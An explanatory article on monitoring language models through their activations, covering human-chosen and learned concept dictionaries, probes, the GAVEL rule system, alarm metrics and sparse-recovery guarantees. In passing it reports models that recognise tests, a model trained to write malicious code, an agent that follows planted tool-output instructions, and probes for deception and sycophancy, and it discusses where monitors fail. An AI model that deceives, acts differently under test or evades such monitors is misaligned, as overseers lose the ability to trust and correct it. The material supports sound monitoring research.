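# Human-Chosen and Learned Concept Dictionaries for Monitoring AI Models

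## How a monitor reads a model's activations

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and turns the result back into text. Activation monitoring means inspecting the intermediate numbers, called activations, while the model runs, to catch misuse by users or misbehaviour by the model. People can't read the raw numbers directly, so a monitor needs a way to translate them into concepts. One way is to use a dictionary, which is a collection of directions in the space of those numbers, each standing for a concept such as "poison", "French" or "being tested". People can choose the concepts first and then look for matching directions, or they can let an algorithm find directions first and then work out what each one means. The order affects which harms the dictionary has entries for, and so which ones the monitor can catch.

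### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, so that, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update,

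stream after layer ℓ = stream before layer ℓ + attention output + MLP output.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. Within each layer, attention mostly moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the information at each position separately. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, multiplying the vector once by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next token.

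A concept can lie along any direction in the residual stream, because nothing in the transformer's design singles out the coordinate axes. A single number in the activation vector therefore need not mean anything by itself. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to one direction φ, and that the dot product φ·x measures how strongly the concept is present in activation x. There is decent evidence for this. Simple linear classifiers detect many concepts, and adding a concept's direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. There are also counterexamples, such as concepts that seem to need several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and a dictionary of directions can be no better than that approximation.

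A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but models appear to represent far more concepts than that. A second hypothesis, superposition, is that they do so by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of the concepts on other directions, but the scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once. Superposition would explain why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It remains a hypothesis, though, and Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such mixed neurons arose even when the concepts did not outnumber the neurons.

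### The equation x = Dz + r

Put the two hypotheses together and an activation becomes a sum of a few concept directions, plus whatever they fail to account for:

x = Dz + r

Here x is the activation, and D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are directions scaled to length one. The sparse code z holds one weight per atom, nearly all of them zero, and r is the remainder, which is unrelated to the residual stream. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines sparsity as having at most k nonzero weights, with k far smaller than the number of concepts. Some condition like this is necessary because, with more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same activation, and sparsity gives a reason to prefer one of them.

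Three dimensions are enough to see it work. Take a dictionary of four atoms:

| Atom | Direction |
|---|---|
| chemistry | (1, 0, 0) |
| secrecy | (0, 1, 0) |
| medicine | (0, 0, 1) |
| poison | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) |

Suppose the model's activation is x = (3, 2.2, 0.6) and the code may use two atoms. The best pair is chemistry with weight 1 and poison with weight 3:

1·(1, 0, 0) + 3·(2/3, 2/3, 1/3) = (3, 2, 1)

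r = (3, 2.2, 0.6) − (3, 2, 1) = (0, 0.2, −0.4)

The remainder holds 0.2 of the activation's squared length of 14.2, or about 1.4%. No other pair of atoms leaves less.

The "secrecy" atom has a dot product of 2.2 with x, which looks like a strong reading, but its weight in the sparse code is zero because the "poison" atom overlaps with it and already accounts for nearly all of that 2.2. Dot products and sparse codes are different readings of the same activation, and they differ more as atoms overlap more. The largest overlap between any two atoms in a dictionary is called its mutual coherence.

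If we delete "poison" from the dictionary, the best pair becomes chemistry at 3 and secrecy at 2.2, and the remainder grows only to 2.5%. The fit still looks excellent, but it now attributes the most important concept, poison, to chemistry and secrecy.

### From activation to alarm

A monitor built on a dictionary computes z for each activation and then derives a score. The score can be the weight on one atom, a weighted sum over several, or a property of the remainder, such as its length. In the example, a monitor that uses the weight on "poison" as its score, with a threshold of 2, raises an alarm because the weight is 3. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, with score w·x + b. It amounts to a dictionary with a single atom, where the monitor uses the dot product directly.

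Real prompts have many tokens, so the monitor must also combine their scores into one, and the method matters a good deal. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the others score 0, the maximum is 5 but the average is only 0.05, lower than an ordinary prompt might get by chance. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that averaging can hide a few high scores in this way when they built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their solutions averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also smooth scores over neighbouring tokens while training their probe, but they do it to prevent the opposite problem, in which one token with an unusually high score could cause a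 harmless exchange to be flagged.

The monitor triggers a response when the score passes a threshold. This can be a further check instead of a refusal. In the Google DeepMind design, the probe's score settles the case when it is very low or very high, and a language model reads the prompt in the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling 8% of prompts, the pair had a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, though Kramár and colleagues warn of wide error bars. The Anthropic system runs a linear probe over every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separately trained classifier. Because the first stage only escalates exchanges, it can have a false alarm rate that would be unacceptable if each alarm blocked a user. In a trial on production traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

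Both systems need little extra compute because they use activations the model already computes. A probe adds only a few multiplications, whereas running a second language model of similar size can double the compute.

### Measuring a monitor

Suppose 10,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The monitor flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, is 1%. But 99 of its 179 alarms are false, because harmless prompts are much more common than harmful ones.

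Both numbers depend on the threshold. Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, when they want a single number that does not depend on the threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

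An operator still has to pick a threshold, and a monitor with a good AUROC can be useless at the chosen one. With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor in this example raises no false alarms but catches only one harmful prompt in three. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent for signs that it was about to follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. (Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and marks the test as too small.) The false alarm rate also depends on whether the operator counts by step or by task. If each step of a harmless task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1% chance of at least one.

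All of these figures describe the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a monitor was built on and the data it is used on. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Replacing the monitored model also causes a shift, because the new model produces different activations for the same prompts. If a shift added 0.4 to every score in the example above, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but the false positive rate at the old threshold of 0.75 would rise from zero to one in four.

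Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the probes' thresholds for a 1% false positive rate, then replaced the models with updated versions. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which means about 1,500 false alarms per 10,000 harmless prompts instead of 100. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. A claim that one kind of dictionary detects harm better than another is therefore much more useful when it includes recall at a stated false positive rate, measured on data unlike the training data.

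### What the output leaves out

The best reason to read a model's activations as well as its output is that models carry content they do not write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out an unrelated sentence about a painting. The model copied the sentence, but partway through the word "crookedly", the strongest reading in a range of layers was "orange". When the researchers told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and again none of this appeared in the text.

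Some other readings are directly relevant to safety. The word "fake" appeared in the readings during some evaluations, apparently because the model had recognised a test, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in those of a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. Someone reading only the output would have had to infer this, and might not have been able to. A monitor can also read the activations before the model has written anything, which leaves time to stop an action.

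This advantage has a limit, which Gao states as a small theorem. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the whole input and unlimited computing power could compute them too. The activations therefore contain no information about future behaviour that the input lacks. But they can make that information easier to extract, because a probe that takes little compute can detect something that a reader of the text would need a large model, or a lot of labelled data, to work out. Whether this helps is an empirical question, and sometimes it doesn't. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which tools for reading activations gave AI investigators no advantage over transcripts alone in predicting what a model would do under changed conditions.

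### Names first or directions first

To build a human-chosen dictionary, someone first names the concepts worth watching, then collects examples with and without each one and computes a direction from the difference in activations between the two sets. For a learned dictionary, an algorithm, usually a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active atoms), first fits D to unlabelled activations. People or language models then examine what activates each atom and name it.

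A token-indexed dictionary falls between human-chosen and learned dictionaries. The Jacobian lens, the technique behind the citrus experiment, computes one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary from that token's average effect on the model's later output. The names are therefore fixed in advance, but nobody has to list harms or label examples. The dictionary covers far more concepts than any safety team would think of, but only those that fit in one token. Sparse combinations of its directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, leaving at least 90% in r.

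The argument for choosing concepts in advance is that a safety team usually knows which ones it is worried about. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregate and conquer* that the main difficulty with unsupervised methods is finding a particular concept, such as harmfulness, among everything the algorithm has extracted. Their detectors start from a chosen concept and need as few as 64 labelled prompts for each. The team can also use the labels to measure recall and the false positive rate from the start.

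The case for learning directions before naming concepts is that a list of concepts chosen in advance may be wrong. Nobody can label examples of a failure that nobody has imagined, and a model may use concepts for which people have no word. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) treats discovery as the main purpose of these tools. Barez and colleagues likewise suggest that when unknown failures are the main concern, methods that discover concepts may work better than methods that require a list. They also recommend linear probes for known targets, so the two camps disagree more about what will go wrong than about what each tool does well.

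A learned dictionary still depends on human choice, because it can have millions of atoms and someone has to decide which of them should set off an alarm. It may also miss some concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in the training activations, no method that learns only by rebuilding those activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A person can separate them if they can write an example of one without the other.

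## Dictionaries of concepts chosen by people

Each direction in a human-chosen dictionary comes from example texts with and without a named concept. The choice of texts determines what the direction detects and causes many of the method's failures.

### Turning a concept into a direction

For the concept "threat", the builder collects texts that contain threats and texts that don't, runs them all through the model, and records each text's activation at one layer and token position. The two groups should otherwise differ as little as possible. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an AI agent a recipe with 25 pairs of sentences, where the sentences in each pair differ only in the word that carries the concept.

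The simplest way to get a direction from the two groups is the difference of means. If μ⁺ is the average activation with the concept and μ⁻ the average without it, then

v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖

The division scales v to length one, so it can serve as an atom. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes that the subtraction isolates the concept only if everything else has about the same average in both groups. If the threats are also ruder and shorter than the other texts, v points partly towards rudeness and brevity.

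The alternative is to fit a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The probe turns an activation x into a probability that the concept is present,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and training chooses w and b to minimise

−Σ [y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] + λ‖w‖²

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The last term penalises large weights. It matters because an activation has thousands of dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples a probe can separate the groups by coincidence. The concept's direction is w scaled to length one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why the two directions differ: the difference of means depends only on the two averages, while the probe uses every training activation to separate the groups.

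The direction that detects a concept best need not be the one the model uses to represent it. In a simple example, activations have two dimensions, and the formality of a text adds equally to both. Three threats, from casual to formal, have activations (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). Three harmless texts with the same levels of formality have (−1, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 4). The means are (3, 2) and (1, 2), so the difference of means points along (1, 0). Along that direction the threats score 1, 3 and 5 and the harmless texts score −1, 1 and 3, which gives an AUROC of only 0.78. A lightly penalised probe settles close to the direction (1, −1), which cancels formality and separates the groups perfectly. But adding (2, 0) to any harmless activation produces the activation of the threat with the same formality, and adding a multiple of (1, −1) never does.

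*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic regression with the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression detected best on new kinds of data, but adding the difference of means to the activations moved the model's own judgement of a transcript further. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the difference of means detected best. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that this reversal came from their data, because the sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in the final word, so the usual averaging over tokens diluted the signal. The best layer also varied, from layer 12 of 32 for deception to layer 20 for high stakes.

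Detecting a concept may also require more than one direction or layer. Beaglehole and colleagues train a nonlinear predictor at each layer, find the directions to which its output is most sensitive, and combine the readings from all layers. They learned directions from question answering and tested them on a broader set of hallucinations. The combined detector reached 84.6% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for a logistic probe at the best single layer. Ordinary linear regression combined across layers reached 84.0%, so most of the gain in that test didn't require the nonlinear predictor.

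### From single concepts to long lists

Been Kim and colleagues at Google introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, for image classifiers. To test whether a classifier used stripes to recognise zebras, they could collect pictures of stripes and random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary, which is the w of a linear probe. They could then measure how often a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. This second step is useful because a probe can detect a concept that the network represents but never uses.

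In 2020, Koh and colleagues made the concepts part of the network. Their concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a simple function then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A doctor could see that the model graded an X-ray as severe because it detected a bone spur, and could correct that concept if the model had detected it wrongly. The original design needed experts to label the concepts in every training example. Later versions used large pretrained models to supply the labels, which made much longer lists practical.

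SpLiCE (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a dictionary of thousands of common words and phrases. It works with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space, so a word's own vector can serve as an atom and nobody has to collect pictures of each concept. SpLiCE approximates an image's vector with a few of these atoms, using the equation x = Dz + r, where D is the dictionary of word vectors.

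*PaCE* (2024) applied the same idea to the activations of language models. Its dictionary has about 40,000 concepts and was built from activations on sentences that a language model wrote about each concept. PaCE represents an activation as a sparse combination of concept directions, then subtracts the components on a list of undesirable concepts before the model continues. The argument for such a large dictionary is that a word's activation depends on its context, which a combination drawn from many concepts can capture better than a single direction can. But many of the directions overlap, which makes similar concepts harder to tell apart.

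### Compiling the list

Ordinary vocabulary is a poor starting point for a safety team that wants a list of concepts covering harm. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 483 concepts for *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which studies why people and language models disagree about which texts are unsafe. They used GPT-4o to list the safety-relevant words and phrases in each text in BeaverTails, a large dataset of prompts and responses with safety labels. They then turned each phrase into a single vector with an embedding model and removed near-duplicates, meaning phrases with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Finally, they clustered the remaining phrases and had GPT-4o name each cluster, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition".

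The concepts are factual. "Weaponry" means that a text mentions weapons, whether or not the mention is harmful. A separate model learns to judge harm from each annotator's labels, for instance as a set of rules that marks a text unsafe if any one rule matches. The rules that best fitted GPT-4o's labels for texts about drugs and weapons included "weaponry" alone and "substances AND drug consumption methods". The full set matched GPT-4o's labels on 81% of texts.

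This vocabulary labels texts, not activations. The embedding model compares each text with each concept, and a cutoff determines which concepts are marked as present, about ten per text on average. The model to be monitored is not involved. To monitor it with these concepts, a builder would still have to gather texts with and without each one, record the model's activations and compute 483 directions. The builder would also have to check for near-duplicates again, because two concepts that are well apart in the embedding model can have nearly the same direction in the monitored model.

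The list also reflects the data it came from. When Oesterling and colleagues fitted new rules to the human labels of a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the rules found 62% of the unsafe texts, compared with 88% on the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails. WildGuardMix covers many more kinds of harm, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. For a third dataset, in which annotators judged only the chatbot's reply, the researchers needed new concepts such as "model: changing the subject", because "weaponry" is present whether the user or the chatbot brings up weapons.

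### GAVEL: rules over concepts

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a specific misuse scenario, such as a scammer posing as the tax authority, rather than from a dataset. It breaks the scenario into parts that other scenarios can reuse, called cognitive elements, and lists 23 of them. Some are instructions to the user ("click", "send"), some are tasks or behaviours of the model ("create content", "threaten", "masquerade as human"), and the rest are topics ("taxation", "ethnoracial identity").

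Harms are split into separate elements to make detection more precise. A detector trained on a hate speech dataset tends to flag harmless conversations about ethnic groups, because the training examples share that topic. If the topic and the hatred are separate elements, a rule can require both.

For each element, GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts that express it, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for a threat. Feeding these texts to the monitored model produced activations that matched the element only weakly. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore put each text into the prompt "Think about [element name] while revising the following: [text]" and recorded the activations while the model wrote its revision. This gave higher classification accuracy than feeding in the texts directly or asking for a revision without naming the element.

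For each token the model writes, GAVEL takes the attention output at every layer from about 13 to 26 and joins these vectors end to end, giving about 57,000 numbers per token in the open model Mistral-7B. A small recurrent network reads five tokens at a time and gives a separate probability for each element. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, so a token can count as both "threaten" and "taxation". GAVEL has a human-chosen vocabulary, but because its network is nonlinear, it has no atoms and therefore no sparse code or remainder.

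The training labels are cruder than this output because each text counts as an example of one element and a counterexample of the other 22. The threat quoted above demands money, but its label trains the network to treat "send" as absent. The network still detected several elements on the same token in 54% of dialogues. This is evidence that its outputs can overlap, but it doesn't show that each detection was correct.

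A rule then combines the elements with AND, OR and NOT. This is the one for phishing:

**refuse if** create content **AND** (click **OR** provide **OR** personal information)

GAVEL evaluates the rule over a window of the last N tokens and counts an element as present if the network detected it anywhere in the window. Suppose the network detects "create content" at token 40 and "click" at token 210. With a window of 100 tokens, the rule doesn't trigger, because the first detection is outside the window by token 210. If the window covers the whole conversation, as it usually did in the experiments, the rule triggers a refusal at token 210. As written, the rule also covers a request for a newsletter with a "register here" link, but anyone who reads it can see this and add a condition.

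An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can use a score instead. For a rule that requires k elements, the score is the geometric mean of their probabilities, (p₁ × … × pₖ)^(1/k). A missing element lowers this score sharply. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.34, while the ordinary average is 0.62.

### How well the rules worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and romance scams. For each kind, they had GPT-4.1 write 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They set aside 50 of the 150 harmful conversations for choosing thresholds. The table gives the averages on Mistral-7B.

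| Method | What it does | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Applies rules to 23 elements | 0.99 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier | Learns each misuse directly from activations | 0.97 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta's classifier for text | 0.87 | 3% |
| RepBending | Fine-tunes the model to refuse | 0.87 | 2% |
| OpenAI moderation | Classifies text by OpenAI's policy | 0.69 | 0% |
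| Circuit Breakers | Fine-tunes the model to refuse | 0.68 | 6% |
| CAST | Projects activations onto a harm direction | 0.68 | 60% |
| Perspective | Google's score for toxic text | 0.53 | 2% |
| JBShield | Looks for jailbreak concepts in activations | 0.41 | 1% |

Several of these comparisons are uneven. Perspective scores toxicity, so it isn't designed to detect a polite tax scam. The fine-tuned models aren't detectors, so the researchers counted a refusal to repeat a harmful prompt as a detection. The activation classifier is the closest match to GAVEL, since it uses the same attention outputs and differs mainly in learning whole misuses instead of elements. GAVEL has a slightly higher AUROC than the classifier and a larger advantage in false positives, especially for phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations.

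On ordinary conversations, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the activation classifier. It flagged 8.8% of conversations from UltraChat, a set of general chatbot dialogues, and 0.8% from DialogSum, a set of everyday dialogues. The activation classifier flagged 3% and 0%. A rate of 8.8% means 880 false alarms per 10,000 harmless chats, far too many if each one triggers a refusal. The long window may be partly responsible, since a long conversation gives each element many chances to appear once. GAVEL's false positive rates also vary between experiments. For e-commerce scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in a test of different activations.

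That last test is the reason for choosing attention outputs, which gave an average recall of 95.5%, compared with 82.3% for MLP activations. More than half of the gap comes from a single category, racist content, where recall was 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP activations. Without that category, the averages are 95.0% and 88.8%. The false positive rate on general harmless data supports the choice more strongly, since it fell from 20.4% with MLP activations to 1.0% with attention outputs.

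Given the conversation and a description of each misuse, GPT-4 spotted plain violations about as well as GAVEL. It did much worse when the researchers hid the harmful content in unrelated chatter, with recall falling to 12% for conversations that encourage delusions and 15% for election propaganda, while GAVEL's recall stayed above 85% in every category. Nobody has yet shown how well GAVEL detects misuse when an attacker tries to avoid triggering the elements themselves, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave this to future work.

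Other teams can reuse the texts and rules, much as security teams share rules for detecting malware. The owner of a new model has to record its activations and train a new network, but doesn't have to write new examples. The same material worked on Llama3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B. The English texts also worked for conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, with recall of at least 86% in the four categories tested. An operator can also write a rule for a new policy without retraining, as long as the list already has the elements the rule needs.

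### What the labels really teach

The most common problem is that labels track a text's topic instead of the intended concept. For example, Oesterling and colleagues' method learned a rule from WildGuardMix that marks any text that mentions vaccination as unsafe, probably because most of the few texts about vaccines in that dataset were misinformation. A reader can spot and delete this rule because it is written in words, but couldn't see the same mistake inside a single direction for "harmful".

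Bajwa and Poesio tried to block such shortcuts when they built their sycophancy data. A sycophantic reply repeats the user's belief, so a probe could score well just by detecting repetition. In 29% of their non-sycophantic examples, therefore, the reply honestly agrees with a user who is right. But they didn't measure how well the probes told the two kinds of agreement apart, and they acknowledge that the probes' scores may partly reflect this repetition.

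Their deception data show that even carefully matched examples can differ from real use. Both examples in each training pair contained the same true fact, cut off before the end, but one system prompt told the model to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive. The probes read only the tokens of the fact, because the system prompt gives away the label. On held-out pairs, three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000. Four of the five stayed above 0.95 on another dataset in which the answers were identical and only the system prompt differed. But on role-play scenarios in which the answer itself was honest or deceptive, the best probe reached only 0.706. Perhaps the probes had learned to recognise a model under instructions to deceive rather than a lie. The model's size may matter too, since a probe from earlier work scored 0.964 on the same scenarios with a 70-billion-parameter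 model.

The probes for high-stakes situations had a similar problem. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on single messages written by a language model. When they tested the probes on real conversations, the AUROC of each fell by between 0.20 and 0.28, and the highest was 0.774.

GAVEL may have this problem for two reasons. Its training activations come from a model told to think about the concept, an instruction nobody gives in real use. GPT-4.1 also wrote the training texts and the test conversations, so the detector may rely on GPT-4.1's phrasing habits. Tests of an automated version of GAVEL on existing datasets offer a partial check. This version, which generates its own elements and rules, caught 97% of politically risky content and 91% to 98% of hate speech, but only 76% of phishing guidance. The handwritten phishing rule caught about 95% in GPT-4.1's conversations. Rozenfeld and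 colleagues give no false positive rates for the existing datasets, so the higher figures are hard to interpret.

Concept scores can also carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, which researchers on concept bottleneck models call concept leakage. Suppose a "threat" detector gives 0.3 to texts about taxes and 0.1 to texts about sport, and none of the texts contains a threat. A classifier trained on the scores can learn that 0.3 means taxes. The explanation for its decision would then be "threat", and the classifier would still react to taxes even if "taxation" were removed from the list of concepts.

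Converting scores to yes or no removes this leak, since 0.3 and 0.1 both become "no". Oesterling and colleagues use yes-or-no concepts to keep their rules readable, and GAVEL's rules use them too. Handwritten rules also help, because no training step can fit them to hidden patterns in the scores. Neither measure helps if a detector's score crosses the threshold for the wrong reason, and a classifier trained on hundreds of yes-or-no answers can still pick up information from their combinations. This can improve its accuracy most when the list lacks a concept needed for the task.

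## Telling similar concepts apart: coherence and sparse recovery

Detectors can interfere with one another even when every direction in the dictionary is correct. Suppose a monitor has atoms for "deception" and "fiction" with a cosine similarity of 0.6, perhaps because both concepts involve writing things that aren't true. If the monitor scores each concept by its atom's dot product with the activation, a model that writes an ordinary short story gets a deception score of 0.6. The monitor can correct for the overlap, but this amplifies noise, and correcting becomes much harder once the dictionary has more atoms than the activation has dimensions.

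### Solving for two concepts at once

In symbols, the mutual coherence of a dictionary is

μ = max |aᵢ · aⱼ| over all pairs with i ≠ j

A dictionary with only "deception" and "fiction" has μ = 0.6. Suppose the activation is exactly the "fiction" atom. Its dot products are 0.6 with "deception" and 1 with "fiction", and each of them mixes the two weights in the code:

z(deception) + 0.6 · z(fiction) = 0.6

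0.6 · z(deception) + z(fiction) = 1

The only solution is 0 for deception and 1 for fiction, which is correct. For any two atoms with cosine μ, the same algebra gives

z(deception) = (deception dot product − μ · fiction dot product) / (1 − μ²)

A linear probe can learn this subtraction by itself if its training data include fiction without deception, much as the probe in the earlier example learned to cancel formality. Without such examples, the subtraction would not help the probe fit its training data.

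Solving for the weights amplifies noise. Suppose every dimension of the activation also contains independent noise with variance σ². The dot product with "deception" then has variance σ², but the solved weight has variance σ²/(1 − μ²). The solved weight depends only on the part of the "deception" direction that is perpendicular to "fiction". That part has length √(1 − μ²), or 0.8 here, so the formula has to scale it up to recover the full weight, which scales up the noise too.

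The table shows how this affects false alarms on a story with a fiction weight of 1 and no deception. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm when the deception reading passes 0.5.

| Cosine | Noise variance after solving | False alarms, dot product | False alarms, solving for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 times | 16% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 times | 69% | 2% |
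| 0.8 | 2.8 times | 93% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times | 99% | 22% |

Solving is far better in every row, but at 0.95 it still fails on about one story in five, and it misses the same share of activations with a deception weight of 1. A cleverer formula wouldn't help much, because pure fiction and pure deception are then only 0.32 apart, and even the best possible rule for distinguishing them is wrong 21% of the time at this noise level. Averaging over several tokens helps, as long as the noise differs from token to token.

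The method extends to longer lists. If a dictionary has fewer atoms than the activation has dimensions, and no atom is a combination of the others, one fixed matrix gives all the weights at once. This would work for the 483 safety concepts of Oesterling and colleagues in a model with 4,096 dimensions, and would take about two million multiplications per token. The noise factor becomes 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of an atom's squared length that the other atoms can jointly reconstruct. An atom with R² = 0.9 has ten times the noise variance, even if it doesn't overlap much with any single other atom.

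This fails for a dictionary such as PaCE's, with about 40,000 concepts, because there are more unknown weights than equations. The monitor has to assume that only a few concepts are active and identify which ones.

### Choosing atoms one after another

Checking every combination is out of the question, since there are about 3 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 10 atoms from 40,000. Pursuit algorithms build up the code one atom at a time instead. Orthogonal matching pursuit, which several research groups invented separately, works like this:

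1. Start with an empty code, so that the remainder is the whole activation.
2. Compute the dot product of every atom with the remainder, and select the atom with the largest absolute value.
3. Refit the weights of all the selected atoms together, by least squares.
4. Subtract the result from the activation to get a new remainder. Stop if it is small enough, and otherwise return to step 2.

The four-atom dictionary from earlier, with chemistry (1, 0, 0), secrecy (0, 1, 0), medicine (0, 0, 1) and poison (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), shows the algorithm at work. Let the activation be (3, 2, 1), which is exactly 1 × chemistry + 3 × poison. These are the dot products at each step:

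| Step | Chemistry | Secrecy | Medicine | Poison | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.67 | poison |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.44 | −0.22 | 0 | chemistry |

After the first step, poison has a weight of 3.67, which is too high because it includes some of the chemistry. The refit after the second step corrects the weights to 1 and 3, and the remainder is zero.

Plain matching pursuit, an older and simpler version, skips the refit. It would keep poison at 3.67, give chemistry only 0.56, and then select secrecy, which isn't present.

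But refitting can't undo a wrong selection. The original example had a slightly different activation, (3, 2.2, 0.6), and its best pair was still chemistry and poison. Orthogonal matching pursuit again selects poison first, but the dot product with the remainder that is largest in magnitude is now −0.62, for medicine. The result is poison at 3.9 and medicine at −0.7, which leaves 2.3% of the squared length unexplained instead of 1.4%. A small amount of noise replaced chemistry with a negative amount of medicine. A version that allows only positive weights selects the correct pair.

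Basis pursuit chooses all the weights together instead of selecting atoms one at a time. Among the codes that rebuild the activation exactly, it finds the one whose absolute weights have the smallest sum. This code tends to have few nonzero weights. Computers can solve this standard optimisation problem reliably, though it usually takes longer than selecting atoms one at a time.

### When recovery is certain

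In the early 2000s, David Donoho and Michael Elad, and also Rémi Gribonval and Morten Nielsen, proved that basis pursuit recovers the correct code whenever the number of active atoms k satisfies

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

*Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) proved the same for orthogonal matching pursuit. The result assumes that the dictionary is known and that the activation contains nothing except the k atoms.

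Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, give a short proof for orthogonal matching pursuit. Let M be the largest absolute weight in the correct code. The atom with that weight has a dot product with the activation of at least M − (k − 1)μM in absolute value, because each of the other k − 1 active atoms can cancel at most μM of it. An inactive atom overlaps with k active ones, so its dot product is at most kμM. The first selection must therefore be an active atom if

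1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ

which rearranges to the bound above. The new remainder is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the argument applies again at the next step. The refit makes the remainder perpendicular to every atom already selected, so the algorithm never selects one twice. After k steps it has found them all.

No bound based on μ alone can improve on this one. For example, three atoms in a plane at 120° to one another have a coherence of 0.5, so the bound is 1.5 and guarantees recovery only when one atom is active. If two of the atoms are active with weight 1, the activation is the same as if only the third were active with weight −1. No algorithm can determine from the activation alone which code is the true one, and any algorithm that selects the sparser code will choose the wrong one.

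### How many concepts the guarantee covers

Coherence can't be arbitrarily small when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. For N atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound is

μ ≥ √( (N − d) / (d(N − 1)) )

With 100,000 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, this gives

μ ≥ √( 95,904 / (4,096 × 99,999) ) = 0.0153

and ½(1 + 1/0.0153) is about 33.2. Even the best conceivable dictionary of this size therefore has a guarantee for at most 33 active concepts. The number of atoms makes little difference at this point, since the limit for an unlimited number is still 32. The number of dimensions matters more, but doubling the guarantee takes about four times as many.

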